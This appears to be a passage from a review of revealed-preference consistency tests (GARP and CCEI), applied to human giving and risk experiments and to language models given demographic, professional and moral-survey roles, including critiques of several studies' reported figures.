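The 176 participants were volunteers from university economics courses. In each problem, a participant had between 40 and 100 tokens to keep or pass to a stranger, and was told how many points a token was worth to each of them. In one problem a token was worth three points to the participant and one to the stranger, so the participant gave up three points for each point the stranger received. The first 142 participants faced eight problems and the last 34 faced 11. Afterwards the experimenters picked one problem at random and paid out the result at ten cents a point.

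The test can detect inconsistent choices only if budgets cross. If an experimenter changes only the sum to divide, as in ordinary dictator games, the budget lines are parallel. A person with 100 tokens can afford every division of 60, but a person with 60 can't afford any division that uses all 100, so the two choices can't conflict. Changing only the price doesn't help if one budget still lies inside the other. Andreoni and Miller changed endowments and prices together, and 17 of the 28 pairs among their first eight budgets cross.

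How easily participants can contradict themselves also depends on where two budgets cross. A budget of 40 tokens, each worth three points if kept and one if passed, crosses its mirror image, 40 tokens worth one point if kept and three if passed, where each person gets 30 points. To contradict themselves, participants would have to pass more than 30 tokens when a passed token is worth one point and keep more than 30 when it is worth three. Few people would do that, and even someone choosing at random does it only one time in 16. The first budget also crosses a budget of 100 tokens, each worth one point to either person, where the giver gets 90 points and the stranger 10. Here participants contradict themselves if they pass more than 10 of the 40 tokens and fewer than 10 of the 100. This crossing is much closer to what people choose, since participants passed on average 8 of the 40 tokens and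 23 of the 100.

Of the 176 participants, 18 violated GARP. Fourteen of them did so only because of an exact tie, so their CCEI was still 1. For instance, a participant who keeps everything earns exactly 120 points under either of two budgets. Passing a few tokens under the one where giving costs more, and none under the other, produces such a violation. The other four participants had CCEIs of 0.98, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.83. Andreoni and Miller's figure of over 98 percent choosing consistently counts everyone with a CCEI above Varian's cut-off of 0.95. If any GARP violation counts as inconsistent, the figure is 90 percent.

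Random choosers would have done far worse. In simulations, 78 percent of them failed with eight budgets and 95 percent with 11. Artificial participants assembled from real people's answers failed nearly as often, at 76 and 86 percent. The high pass rate therefore can't be explained by everyone choosing in a region where the budgets couldn't detect inconsistency.

### Different kinds of generosity

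Three simple utility functions exactly fitted the choices of 43 percent of participants. Forty people kept everything. Another 25 always gave both people the same number of points, as if maximizing the smaller of the two payoffs. Another 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points for it, as if maximizing the total.

The equalizers and the total-maximizers respond in opposite ways when the relative value of kept and passed tokens changes. If each of 40 tokens is worth three points when kept and one when passed, an equalizer passes 30 tokens and a total-maximizer passes none. When the values are reversed, the equalizer passes only 10 and the total-maximizer passes all 40. Both could claim to be following an instruction to be generous, and average giving at a single set of token values wouldn't distinguish them.

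Andreoni and Miller sorted the other participants by which of the three patterns their choices came closest to. Counting the exact cases, 47 percent were nearest to selfish, 30 percent to equalizing and 22 percent to maximizing the total. For each inexact group they fitted a utility function of the form

U = (a sᵖ + (1 − a) oᵖ)^(1/p),

where s is the giver's payoff, o is the stranger's, a is the weight on the giver, and p (at most 1) governs how readily the giver trades one payoff for the other. At the fitted values, the group nearest to maximizing the total keeps about 91 percent of its tokens when a point for the stranger costs two of its own, but only 38 percent when it costs half a point. The group nearest to equalizing hardly responds, keeping 57 and 66 percent.

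Ordinary budgets can't separate selfish people from spiteful ones, so Andreoni and Miller gave the last 34 participants five extra problems. In each, the two people held fixed numbers of tokens, and the participant chose what every token was worth, from zero to ten cents. A participant holding 10 tokens against the stranger's 130 could therefore reduce the stranger's earnings only by reducing their own. Eight of the 34 chose less than ten cents at least once, mostly when the stranger held more tokens. For four of these eight, no well-behaved ranking could explain all their choices, even one that allowed for envy.

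Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, later presented the problems graphically and collected many more choices from each person. They again found that demand theory described the choices very well and that preferences ranged from maximizing the total to pure selfishness.

### Benchmarks from choices about risk

The best-known human scores come from experiments on risk, in which people divide money between two assets instead of two people. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) asked 93 students and staff at Berkeley to divide a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Each person made 50 such choices by clicking on a budget line that a computer had drawn at random. The mean CCEI was 0.954, against 0.60 for simulated random choosers. People's choices differed widely.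 One person always held nearly equal amounts in both accounts, while another spent nearly equal amounts on each.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013; journal version 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave the test to 1,182 adults from a representative online panel in the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices, and the mean CCEI was 0.881. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher. Among households with similar income, education and composition, those where the person who ran the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average. This link suggests that the scores reflect something lasting about people, though the study can't establish that consistency makes them richer. The link is compatible with the low reliability that Nitsch and colleagues found, because a measure too noisy to rank two individuals can still show a pattern across hundreds.

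The Dutch data also show that a high score is weak evidence of good choices. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so putting more into the account with the higher price was a mistake whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet someone who put everything into the same account every time would have a CCEI of 1. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* reports that people with perfect scores made this mistake about as often as everyone else. To detect it, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped, then scored the combined set. The mean score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The same method would suit a model told to treat two recipients alike, since an impartial ranking has to account for both the original and the swapped choices.

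Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, added a third account. Their 154 participants knew that one account would pay with probability one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. Only 20 participants passed GARP in this experiment, which is the 50-budget one mentioned earlier. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) confirm that count in *Ever since Ellsberg*.

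Ahn and colleagues report a mean CCEI of 0.945 for this experiment, while Aguiar and Kashaev report 0.870 for the same data. The higher figure is more plausible. By the original count, 93 people scored above 0.95 and another 34 above 0.90, so a mean of 0.870 would require the other 27 to average below 0.56. But Dembo and colleagues find that 95.5 percent of participants score above 0.7 even on a stricter measure that can never exceed the CCEI.

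### Why scores from different designs do not compare

| Experiment | Goods | Budgets | People | People who passed GARP | Mean CCEI | Random choosers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, first four sessions | 2 | 8 | 142 | 91% | – | 22% |
| Giving, fifth session | 2 | 11 | 34 | 85% | – | 5% |
| Risk, Dutch panel | 2 | 25 | 1,182 | 23% | 0.881 | 4% |
| Risk, Berkeley | 2 | 50 | 93 | – | 0.954 | 0% |
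| Partly unknown odds, Berkeley | 3 | 50 | 154 | 13% | 0.945 | – |

The Dutch panel was more consistent by pass rate than the Berkeley participants who faced three accounts, but clearly less consistent by mean CCEI. The Dutch participants made half as many choices, so each had fewer chances to make inconsistent ones. Eight budgets form 28 pairs that might conflict, 25 form 300 and 50 form 1,225. An extra choice can turn a pass into a failure or lower a CCEI, but never the reverse.

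Choi and colleagues measured the effect of the number of budgets by simulating random choosers on shorter versions of their own experiment. None of 25,000 random choosers passed GARP with 50 budgets, but 4.3 percent passed with 25 and 20.2 percent with 10. The effect on approximate consistency was even larger, as half of the random choosers with 10 budgets had a CCEI above 0.90. A steered model with a CCEI of 0.90 on 10 such budgets has therefore done no better than a typical random chooser, while the same score on 50 would be strong evidence against random choice.

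How well a test detects random choosers also depends on which budgets it uses. About as many random choosers pass with Andreoni and Miller's 11 hand-picked budgets as with 25 budgets drawn at random. An experimenter who makes sure that the budget lines cross can therefore ask fewer than half as many questions.

With three goods, choices can form a longer cycle without any two of them conflicting directly, but people seldom failed that way. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) gave 168 people 50 budgets with three assets and known odds. Only 16 percent passed, but everyone who failed had at least one direct conflict between two choices. The third asset made little difference to approximate consistency. About 65 percent of participants scored above 0.95 with two assets, compared with 60 and 63 percent in the two experiments with three.

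Having more goods to choose among may matter more. Andreoni and Miller cite experiments by Sippel in 1997 with eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95 percent of people violated GARP over only 10 budgets. Those people were choosing among things to consume, not amounts of money, so the number of goods may not be the only reason so many violated GARP.

We therefore have to compare a model's score with the scores of people who faced the same budgets in the same format, so Chen and colleagues tested 347 people as well as GPT.

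### What a utility function for giving leaves open

Andreoni and Miller concluded that altruism is rational, in the sense that most people's giving was consistent with a well-behaved utility function. To show that such functions are useful, they used them to predict behaviour in other experiments. The predictions matched average giving in several earlier dictator games. For an earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate, the functions implied cooperation between 6 and 22 percent of the time. The actual rate was 20 percent, but the range was too wide for this to be a demanding test.

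These experiments don't show why people give. A participant who always equalized the payoffs may have disliked inequality, felt bound by a norm of sharing, or wanted a rule that saved effort. All three motives would produce the same choices and the same utility function. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that people may cope with a complex choice about risk by adopting a simple rule, in which case the preference ordering their choices reveal may not be their true one.

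Giving also seems to depend on more than the two payoffs. Andreoni and Miller left two well-known dictator experiments out of their comparison because these used a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters can't learn who gave what. People in those experiments gave away only 9 and 15 percent on average, compared with 23 percent in Andreoni and Miller's own experiment when the recipient gained exactly what the giver gave up. A utility function over two amounts of money has no term for who is watching. Andreoni and Miller therefore claimed only that preferences are well behaved while circumstances stay fixed, and left the question of how preferences shift with circumstances to later work.

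## GPT models choosing from budgets under demographic and professional roles

Researchers can study how preferences shift with circumstances more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can change the model's assigned role by editing one sentence. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023, in the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo described earlier. The model and its scores are long outdated, but later researchers copied the design, and its failures show what can go wrong when researchers ask a model budget questions.

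### Near-perfect scores on four kinds of choice

Chen and colleagues instructed GPT to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each task, it had 100 points to spend on two goods, and each point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of a good. Each set of 25 tasks used one of four pairs of goods: two assets of which only one would pay out, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each set 100 times at temperature zero, for 10,000 choices in all. They also tested 347 people from a representative American panel. About a third did the tasks in this form, and the rest saw one of two changed formats.

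The table shows mean CCEIs and how many of GPT's 100 runs satisfied GARP. The last two columns show GPT's scores in the changed formats.

| Choice between | People | GPT | GPT runs passing GARP | GPT, prices restated | GPT, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
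| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT was more consistent than people in all four kinds of choice. The published figures imply that about 44 to 79 percent of people passed GARP, depending on the goods. Passing by luck was unlikely, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers failed, and their average CCEI was about 0.72.

A model that keeps everything also passes, so Chen and colleagues measured how the choices responded to prices. They used the rank correlation between the relative amounts chosen and the relative prices, which is −1 if a chooser always takes relatively more of a good as its relative price falls. The correlation averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

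All 25 tasks went to the model in one continuous exchange, so GPT might have stayed consistent by imitating its earlier answers. Another check in the paper makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Like Andreoni and Miller, Chen and colleagues built artificial participants from resampled real choices. Only 8 to 26 percent of those built from GPT's choices violated GARP, compared with 5 to 19 percent of real GPT runs and at least 95 percent of artificial participants built from people's choices. Separate runs of GPT therefore followed nearly the same preference ordering, so the 100 runs are better seen as repeated measurements of one agent.

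The fitted utility functions, which use Andreoni and Miller's form or a close variant, suggest what that ordering was. The estimates for GPT hardly differed between the four kinds of choice. The weight a on the first good was always 0.50 or 0.51, and p, the readiness to trade one good for the other, lay between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, the weight ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and p from 0.33 to 0.98.

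If a and p both equal one half, maximizing the function means dividing the points between the model and the stranger in proportion to how much a point is worth to each. When a point is worth $0.80 to the model or $0.20 to the stranger, the model keeps 80 points and passes 20. GPT gave this answer in a sample reply to a practice question with those returns. It may therefore have scored highly because it applied the same arithmetic to the two numbers in every question, whether the question was about risk, patience, generosity or groceries. Choices made this way are perfectly coherent, because one preference ordering explains them all, but they are weak evidence that GPT had any particular attitude to the stranger.

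### Two changes of format that broke consistency

Restating the prices from "each point returns 0.80 dollars" to "every 1.25 points return one dollar" lowered GPT's scores in all four kinds of choice. Scores fell most when GPT divided money with a stranger. In that task, 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.90, and the mean of 0.698 was slightly lower than that of random choosers. The price correlation also turned positive, at 0.27, meaning GPT tended to give relatively more money to whichever person was more expensive to pay. GPT answered practice questions in the new format correctly, so it could do the arithmetic when asked.

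With the list of 11 bundles, GPT picked extreme bundles more often and responded less to prices than in the original format, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.59. A coarse list can lower the score of even a consistent chooser if their favourite bundle is missing, but this effect was probably small, because people who chose from such lists scored only about 0.01 lower on average than people who divided the points freely. Restating the prices lowered people's scores by about 0.03. Each of these two changes lowered GPT's score by about 0.15.

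Chen and colleagues conjecture that two habits GPT picked up from its training text affect its choices. Phrases like "50-50 split" are common in writing about dividing things, so GPT may fall back on the midpoint when the wording of a task is unfamiliar. When given a list of options, it may instead follow an "all or nothing" pattern and pick the first or last one.

Neither habit would lower the score if GPT followed it all the time. As earlier examples showed, a model satisfies GARP if it always splits its points equally or if it puts everything into the same good, as it would by always picking the last option. An equal splitter would also have a price correlation of −1, whereas GPT's correlations under restated prices were close to zero for risk and for time. Contradictions arise when a model switches between habits for reasons unrelated to what it gets. Suppose a model has 100 points, each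 worth $0.50 to itself or $1 to a stranger, and it keeps them all. Then the returns swap and it gives them all away. It ends up with $50 for itself in the first task and $50 for the stranger in the second. Each of these bundles would have required only 50 points in the other task, so the CCEI for this pair is 0.50.

A steered model may therefore score poorly for reasons other than the steering, so the researcher first needs to know how the unsteered model scores in the same format.

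### Demographic roles that changed nothing

Chen and colleagues also replaced the "human decision maker" in the instructions with a woman, a man, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary school education, someone with a college education, an Asian person or an African American person. None of the eight roles significantly changed GPT's consistency or its estimated preferences. The weight GPT placed on its own payoff was between 0.510 and 0.514 under every role, compared with 0.512 without one. The weight on money today was 0.505 for the young child and 0.504 for the elderly person, so GPT was about equally patient in both roles.

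Human participants differed more across demographic groups than the GPT models did across demographic roles. Participants who were not white had a CCEI about 0.03 lower on average, and women's giving leaned more toward equal payoffs, though only with marginal significance.

Chen and colleagues see GPT's uniformity as some reassurance that it does not decide better for one group than for another. They also suggest that it may be a side effect of developers' efforts to stop models from producing offensive generalizations about groups. For a study of steering, the result shows that the CCEI alone cannot reveal whether a role changed the model's choices. GPT scored as coherent both as a child and as a pensioner, while making the same choices in both roles. Still, a demographic label is a weak form of steering because it does not specify a value, which leaves no target ordering to compare the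 choices with. A rule based only on the two returns would also produce the same choices whatever the label.

### A report that professional roles destroy consistency

Wen (2025) reported a very different result in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*. Wen gave professional roles to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, and collected 100 sets of 25 choices for each role. The biotechnology expert's role emphasized safety, ethics and research priorities, while the economist's emphasized utility maximization and cost-benefit analysis. The figures for people and GPT are supposed to come from Chen and colleagues.

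| Agent | GARP violations | Mean CCEI | "Correlation with humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

Wen concludes that specialization makes a model less rational, and Andrews cites the study as finding that professional roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP. But the numbers are inconsistent with each other.

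GPT's mean CCEI of 0.873 does not match Chen and colleagues' baseline, which was at least 0.997 for every kind of choice. It is also incompatible with the violation count reported beside it. Any run without a violation has a CCEI of 1, so with only three violations in 100 runs, at least 97 would score 1 and the mean could not be below 0.97.

The biotechnology expert's score has the same problem. With 88 violations across 100 runs, at least 12 runs had none and scored 1. Those 12 alone would contribute 0.12 to the mean, so the other 88 would have to average 0.008 for the mean to be 0.127. This assumes that the violation counts are totals over all 100 runs, which is the natural reading because Wen's table labels the scores as averages but not the counts.

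A CCEI of 0.127 would be hard to explain even without the violation counts. In Chen and colleagues' design, a unit of either good costs between 1 and 10 points, so a bundle that costs 100 points in one task costs at least 10 in any other, and the CCEI cannot fall below 0.1. To score 0.127, an agent must spend almost everything on a good at least six times as expensive as the other, then do the same in another task where the other good is the expensive one. If the returns are spread evenly over their range, only about 1 in 100 sets of 25 budgets contains a pair extreme enough to allow this. An agent that always spent everything on the more expensive good would have an average CCEI of about 0.2.

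Wen does not state the range of prices, and a wider range would allow lower scores. But a processing error is a more likely explanation than a model in an expert role preferring bad deals. For example, if a program recorded two unreadable answers as buying nothing with 100 points, the whole run would score zero.

The last column may be mislabeled. Wen describes it as the rank correlation between each agent's decisions and people's, but that would mean people correlate at −0.75 with themselves. The figure is close to −0.74, the average of Chen and colleagues' price correlations for people over the four kinds of choice. If the column contains price correlations, the biotechnology expert slightly favored whichever good was cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with a score that requires extreme purchases of the more expensive one.

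The economist's 0.298 is at least possible, since an agent that randomly put all its points on one good or the other would average roughly 0.3 on budgets like Chen and colleagues'. But the table gives little reason to attribute such behaviour to the role, because the basic agent, which had no profession, violated GARP more often than the biotechnology expert. Wen also does not explain how the "new" basic agent differs from the original.

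The mechanism that Wen proposes would not lead to inconsistency either. Wen models a specialist as an agent that puts more weight on a professional goal, such as safety, and less on economic rationality. But an expert who buys safety at almost any price still chooses by a single preference ordering, so strong professional values should change that ordering without making the choices inconsistent.

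### Newer models under the same tests

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of professional roles. The team, which includes two of Chen's co-authors, repeated the risk and giving tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers. Each model completed 100 runs.

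Wang and colleagues used the eight demographic roles from the earlier experiment and added six occupations. The prompt for each occupation listed the job's duties, such as studying relationships between quantities and writing research reports for a mathematician. CCEI did not change significantly in any of the 112 comparisons, which covered four models, two kinds of choice and 14 roles. Wang and colleagues did not test o1-mini, so they did not directly replicate Wen's experiment, but their result makes a collapse to 0.127 even harder to believe.

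The same roles did change behaviour in a separate set of games, in which the models divided money with another player, responded to someone else's division, contributed to a common fund or decided how many boxes to open when one of them hid a bomb. Behaviour differed significantly from the no-role condition in 36 percent of comparisons overall, 48 percent for occupations and 26 percent for demographic labels. Roles mattered most when the models stated the smallest offer they would accept from another player, and least when they contributed to the common fund.

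Wang and colleagues conclude that roles affect a model's preferences but not its rationality. However, they base these two claims on different tasks. In the games, each model made one decision per situation, so there was no series of choices to test for a single preference ordering. In the budget tasks, they compared how consistent the choices were under each role, but not which choices the models made. The models may have chosen coherently under each role because the role had no effect on how they divided the points, as with GPT-3.5. Showing that a role produces a new and coherent ordering would require measuring both preferences and consistency on the same choices.

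Changing the format had clearer effects. Wang and colleagues put all 25 tasks into one prompt and, in a separate test, offered a list of 21 possible divisions in steps of five points.

| Model and task | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, giving | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
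| DeepSeek-V3, giving | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, giving | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, giving | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, so not all language models have GPT-3.5's trouble with lists. The small models still had it, and a single long prompt often reduced their consistency more. This matters for research on steering because small open models are often the ones whose weights and activations researchers have the resources to change.

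Larger numbers also changed how Qwen divided its points. When Wang and colleagues multiplied all the returns by 1,000, its score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.802. The change scales every bundle equally, so Qwen would have kept the same score if it had divided its points as before. Temperature settings between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to any of the four models.

Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with restated prices, which had reduced the consistency of GPT-3.5's giving the most. Their budgets also had only two goods, a limitation Andrews points out in the original experiment. Andrews expects consistency tests to detect more inconsistencies in richer settings, where researchers can gather far more data from language models than from people.

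### Roles and attitudes to risk

Other researchers have tested whether roles change a model's fitted attitude to risk. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, descriptions of 400 fictional people. When asked how each person felt about risk as an investor, Llama labelled 44 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women risk-loving. The researchers then asked the models to act as these people and divide $10 between a stock fund and a Treasury note. Llama put an average of $6.33 into stocks as a man and $5.11 as a woman, and it put in less as someone in their fifties than in their twenties.

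These differences disappeared in a more demanding task, in which the models compared gambles, such as a 30 percent chance of $200 and otherwise $100, with seven certain amounts. Liu and colleagues took the amount at which a model's choice switched as the gamble's value to that model. They used these values to fit prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate gains and losses. In the version they used, a gain of x dollars has the value x^α and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^β. When α and β are equal, a λ above 1 means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, as it usually does for people. The fitted parameters did not differ significantly by gender or age. Llama's α, for instance, was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women.

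OLMo's three parameters were all close to 1, roughly what one would expect if it valued each gamble at its average payout. The prompt stated that average, so OLMo may simply have used it.

The task cannot show whether the models were coherent under a role. The instructions required them to accept the largest certain amounts, switch exactly once and reject the rest, so a model that obeyed would choose consistently within a list whatever its preferences. Fitting a formula to the switching points produces parameters even if no single preference ordering explains all the lists.

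Liu and colleagues also retrained both models with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. For each fictional person, the preferred text expressed that person's attitude to risk. The attitudes came from the models' own earlier labels, so the training reinforced any stereotypes in those labels.

Afterwards, λ moved in the intended direction for all four types of person tested. But for people described as cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's λ rose only from 0.32 to 0.55, still well below 1. The α for gains hardly moved.

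Their reading of β is also questionable, because they treat a larger β as a sign of risk-seeking over losses, when in their formula it means the opposite. At β = 1.24, losing $200 is about 2.4 times as bad as losing $100. Leaving aside any distortion of the probabilities, a certain loss of $100 is therefore better than an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Training raised Llama's β to 1.24 for the people who were supposed to seek risk over losses. In the version published at the EMNLP conference, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) claim an improvement only in the loss-related parameters, which include β.

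Roles can have much larger effects when the prompt states a goal. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person, with 150 sessions for each. The rich persona, which had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, usually quit without placing a bet. The poor persona had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks to improve its finances, and it lasted an average of 37 rounds out of a maximum of 50.

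Dubedy takes the gap as a sign that GPT-4.1 reproduces prospect theory without being told to. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its prompts, since one persona's prompt discouraged risk and the other's encouraged it. The starting balance changed along with the goal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Dubedy also did not test whether a single ordering of gambles could explain each persona's bets.

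## Thirty-nine models answering moral questions with priced answers

The budget experiments asked models to divide things that people usually want more of. A model's preferred answer to a moral question may be mild agreement, so researchers can't assume that stronger agreement is better, as they can with more money. The economist Avner Seror adapted the tests to this case with the Priced Survey Methodology, in which moving one answer leaves less room to move the others. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* applies this method to 39 models that were available in October 2024. Those models are long outdated, but the method suits many values that people steer models toward, because a model can have too much or too little of them.

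Each model rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They say that it is morally acceptable to

1. withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm,
2. let machines make morally significant decisions alone if they are more efficient,
3. use personal data without consent for large benefits to society,
4. accept some risk of harm to a few people to save many lives,
5. restrict individual autonomy to improve overall welfare.

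A set of five ratings plays the part of a bundle.

### How one answer costs another

In one round, the first rating costs two points per step and the others cost one. The model has to spend exactly 12 points:

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

Both (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) satisfy this constraint. To agree one step more with the first statement, a model must agree two steps less in total with the other four.

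Suppose the model picks (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) here, then picks (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) when the second rating is the expensive one. Each answer would have cost only 9 points in the other round. If more agreement were always better, these choices would contradict each other, with a CCEI of 9/12, or 0.75.

But a model may prefer to disagree, so the method also changes where it measures from. The possible answers form a five-dimensional box with 32 corners, each a combination of 0s and 5s. From the corner (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first rating costs two points for every step below 5:

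2(5 − q₁) + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

Disagreeing one step more with the first statement now means agreeing two steps less with the others. "More" means further from the corner, whichever direction that is.

GARP comparisons still work if the model's ideal answer lies beyond the 12-point budget. A straight line to the ideal from any answer that costs less than 12 points passes through an answer that costs exactly 12. If moving straight toward the ideal never makes things worse, this second answer is at least as good as the cheaper one. The model could have chosen it, so the model's actual choice must also be at least as good as the cheaper one. To keep the ideal beyond the budget, the study first collects ratings without any constraint and switches to the opposite corner whenever those ratings would cost 12 points or less.

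The theory also needs a replacement for "more is better". Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, first proves a theorem without such a replacement, but any choices would satisfy it. A second theorem adds the condition that utility must rise toward the ideal on each question separately. Each choice then narrows down where the ideal can be. Suppose a respondent must trade agreement with one statement against agreement with another. The ideal can't involve less agreement with the first and more with the second than the chosen answer, because the respondent could have moved along the budget line in that direction and come closer on both. Budgets from other corners rule out other directions.

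Seror tried this on 469 French respondents, who answered two political questions under 19 constraints. On average, a single ideal could explain 82 percent of a person's answers. For the median person, the ideals that explained the most answers covered less than 1 percent of the answer space. Simulated random choosers never reached 100 percent, but the average respondent didn't either, so it's unclear how far 82 percent exceeds chance.

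### More passes than chance would produce

The models completed 160 rounds with prices, five at each of 32 corners, and one unconstrained round. Because they often made arithmetic mistakes, they chose by number from a list of 100 valid answers in the prompt. Each constraint has 521 whole-number solutions, so the list omitted a model's preferred answer about four times in five.

To allow for this, the study compared each model's CCEI with the CCEIs of random choices from the same lists, using its own variant of the test by Cherchye and colleagues. The last two columns below show the results expected if all 39 models had chosen independently at random.

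| Significance level | Models that passed | Expected passes by chance | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 5% | 7 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 | 1.3% |

Seven passes at the 5 percent level are unlikely to be due to luck alone, so at least some models were probably not choosing at random. But about two of the seven could easily have passed by luck, and there is no way to tell which. Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash were the only models that passed at the 1 percent level.

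The list also accidentally repeats some models, because OpenAI offered them under more than one name. At the time, "gpt-4-turbo-preview" was an alias for gpt-4-0125-preview. The model passed as gpt-4-0125-preview, with 2.0 percent of random data sets scoring as high, but failed as "gpt-4-turbo-preview", with 16.2 percent. "gpt-4" was an alias for gpt-4-0613, and the figures for that pair were 96.6 and 24.5 percent. Whether a model passed seems to have depended heavily on the run.

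Rejecting randomness means that the content of the options affected the choices in a way that made the worst contradictions milder, not that a utility function explains the choices. The highest CCEI was 0.417, so even the best model's budgets had to shrink by more than half before its contradictions disappeared. Failing GARP doesn't rule out a utility function either, because the test treats a model as having rejected cheaper answers that were often not on its list. A Richter-style menu test would avoid this problem by comparing each choice only with the other 99 listed options, but far fewer choices could then contradict each other.

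The scores are also doubtful for two reasons. First, the CCEI shrinks every budget toward one fixed point, and a survey with changing corners has no such point. Seror gives this as the reason for counting consistent answers in the French survey instead. Second, the published scores don't fit the described design. If every chosen answer costs 12 points and all costs are whole numbers, the CCEI must be a multiple of one twelfth. But 27 of the 37 scores in the published table, including 0.400 and 0.385, are not. The comparison with random data may still hold if the study scored both the same way.

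### Could a liking for the middle explain the passes?

The study fitted a utility function to each of the seven models that passed at the 5 percent level,

u(q) = −½ Σ aₛ (qₛ − bₛ)²,

where bₛ is the ideal rating of statement s and aₛ is the weight on getting it right. The ideals all lay between 2.20 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. GPT-4 was the most willing to withhold the truth (3.05) and to risk harm to a few (3.06), which Seror reads as a hint of utilitarianism. The weights were also similar across statements, from 0.14 to 0.25, where equal weights would be 0.20.

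A model that answered at random would get much the same estimates. Every corner has an opposite one, and random answers from the two pull the fitted ideal equally far in opposite directions, so it ends up near 2.5. Random answers also don't favor any of the five statements, so their weights come out about equal. The study doesn't report margins of error, so GPT-4's 3.06 may be noise.

The same doubt applies to a gap the study found between models' unconstrained ratings and the ideals fitted to their choices. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, rated every statement 0 without constraints, but its fitted ideals lay between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored itself in the unconstrained round, but choosing haphazardly in the other 160 rounds would produce the same gap.

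A model that really preferred the middle couldn't rate everything 2.5, because that would cost 15 points from any corner, slightly over the budget. The closest answer within budget is two steps from the corner on every question, which costs exactly 12 points at all five sets of prices. A model that chose this answer in every round would give only 2s and 3s and have a CCEI of 1. With only 100 options listed, it would sometimes have to choose an answer farther from the middle. But it would almost always find one with at least three 2s or 3s and no 0s or 5s. Such an answer costs at least 9 points from any corner, so the model's CCEI would be at least 0.75.

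None of the models came close to that, so none had a firm preference for the middle, and short lists can't explain the result. A weak preference for the middle could still explain the passes. The worst contradictions come from extreme answers. For instance, (0, 5, 5, 2, 0) costs 12 points in the first example above but as little as 2 from the corner (0, 5, 5, 0, 0). A model that tends to avoid extreme answers will have milder contradictions than a random chooser, regardless of its preferences about truth or privacy. A tendency to choose extreme answers would have the opposite effect, and may explain why five models did worse than at least 95 percent of the random data sets. A fairer benchmark would use random answers with the same share of 0s and 5s as the model's own.

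The wording of a prompt can also make models favor compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models a choice between the two sides of a dilemma and alternatives that softened or reframed it. All 12 chose the alternatives more often when the prompt stressed resolving conflict than when it was neutral.

### Sorting agents into types

The study also tested whether the seven models that passed shared a moral outlook. Its method comes from *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025) and relies on the fact that the choices of two agents with the same utility function can be pooled without contradiction.

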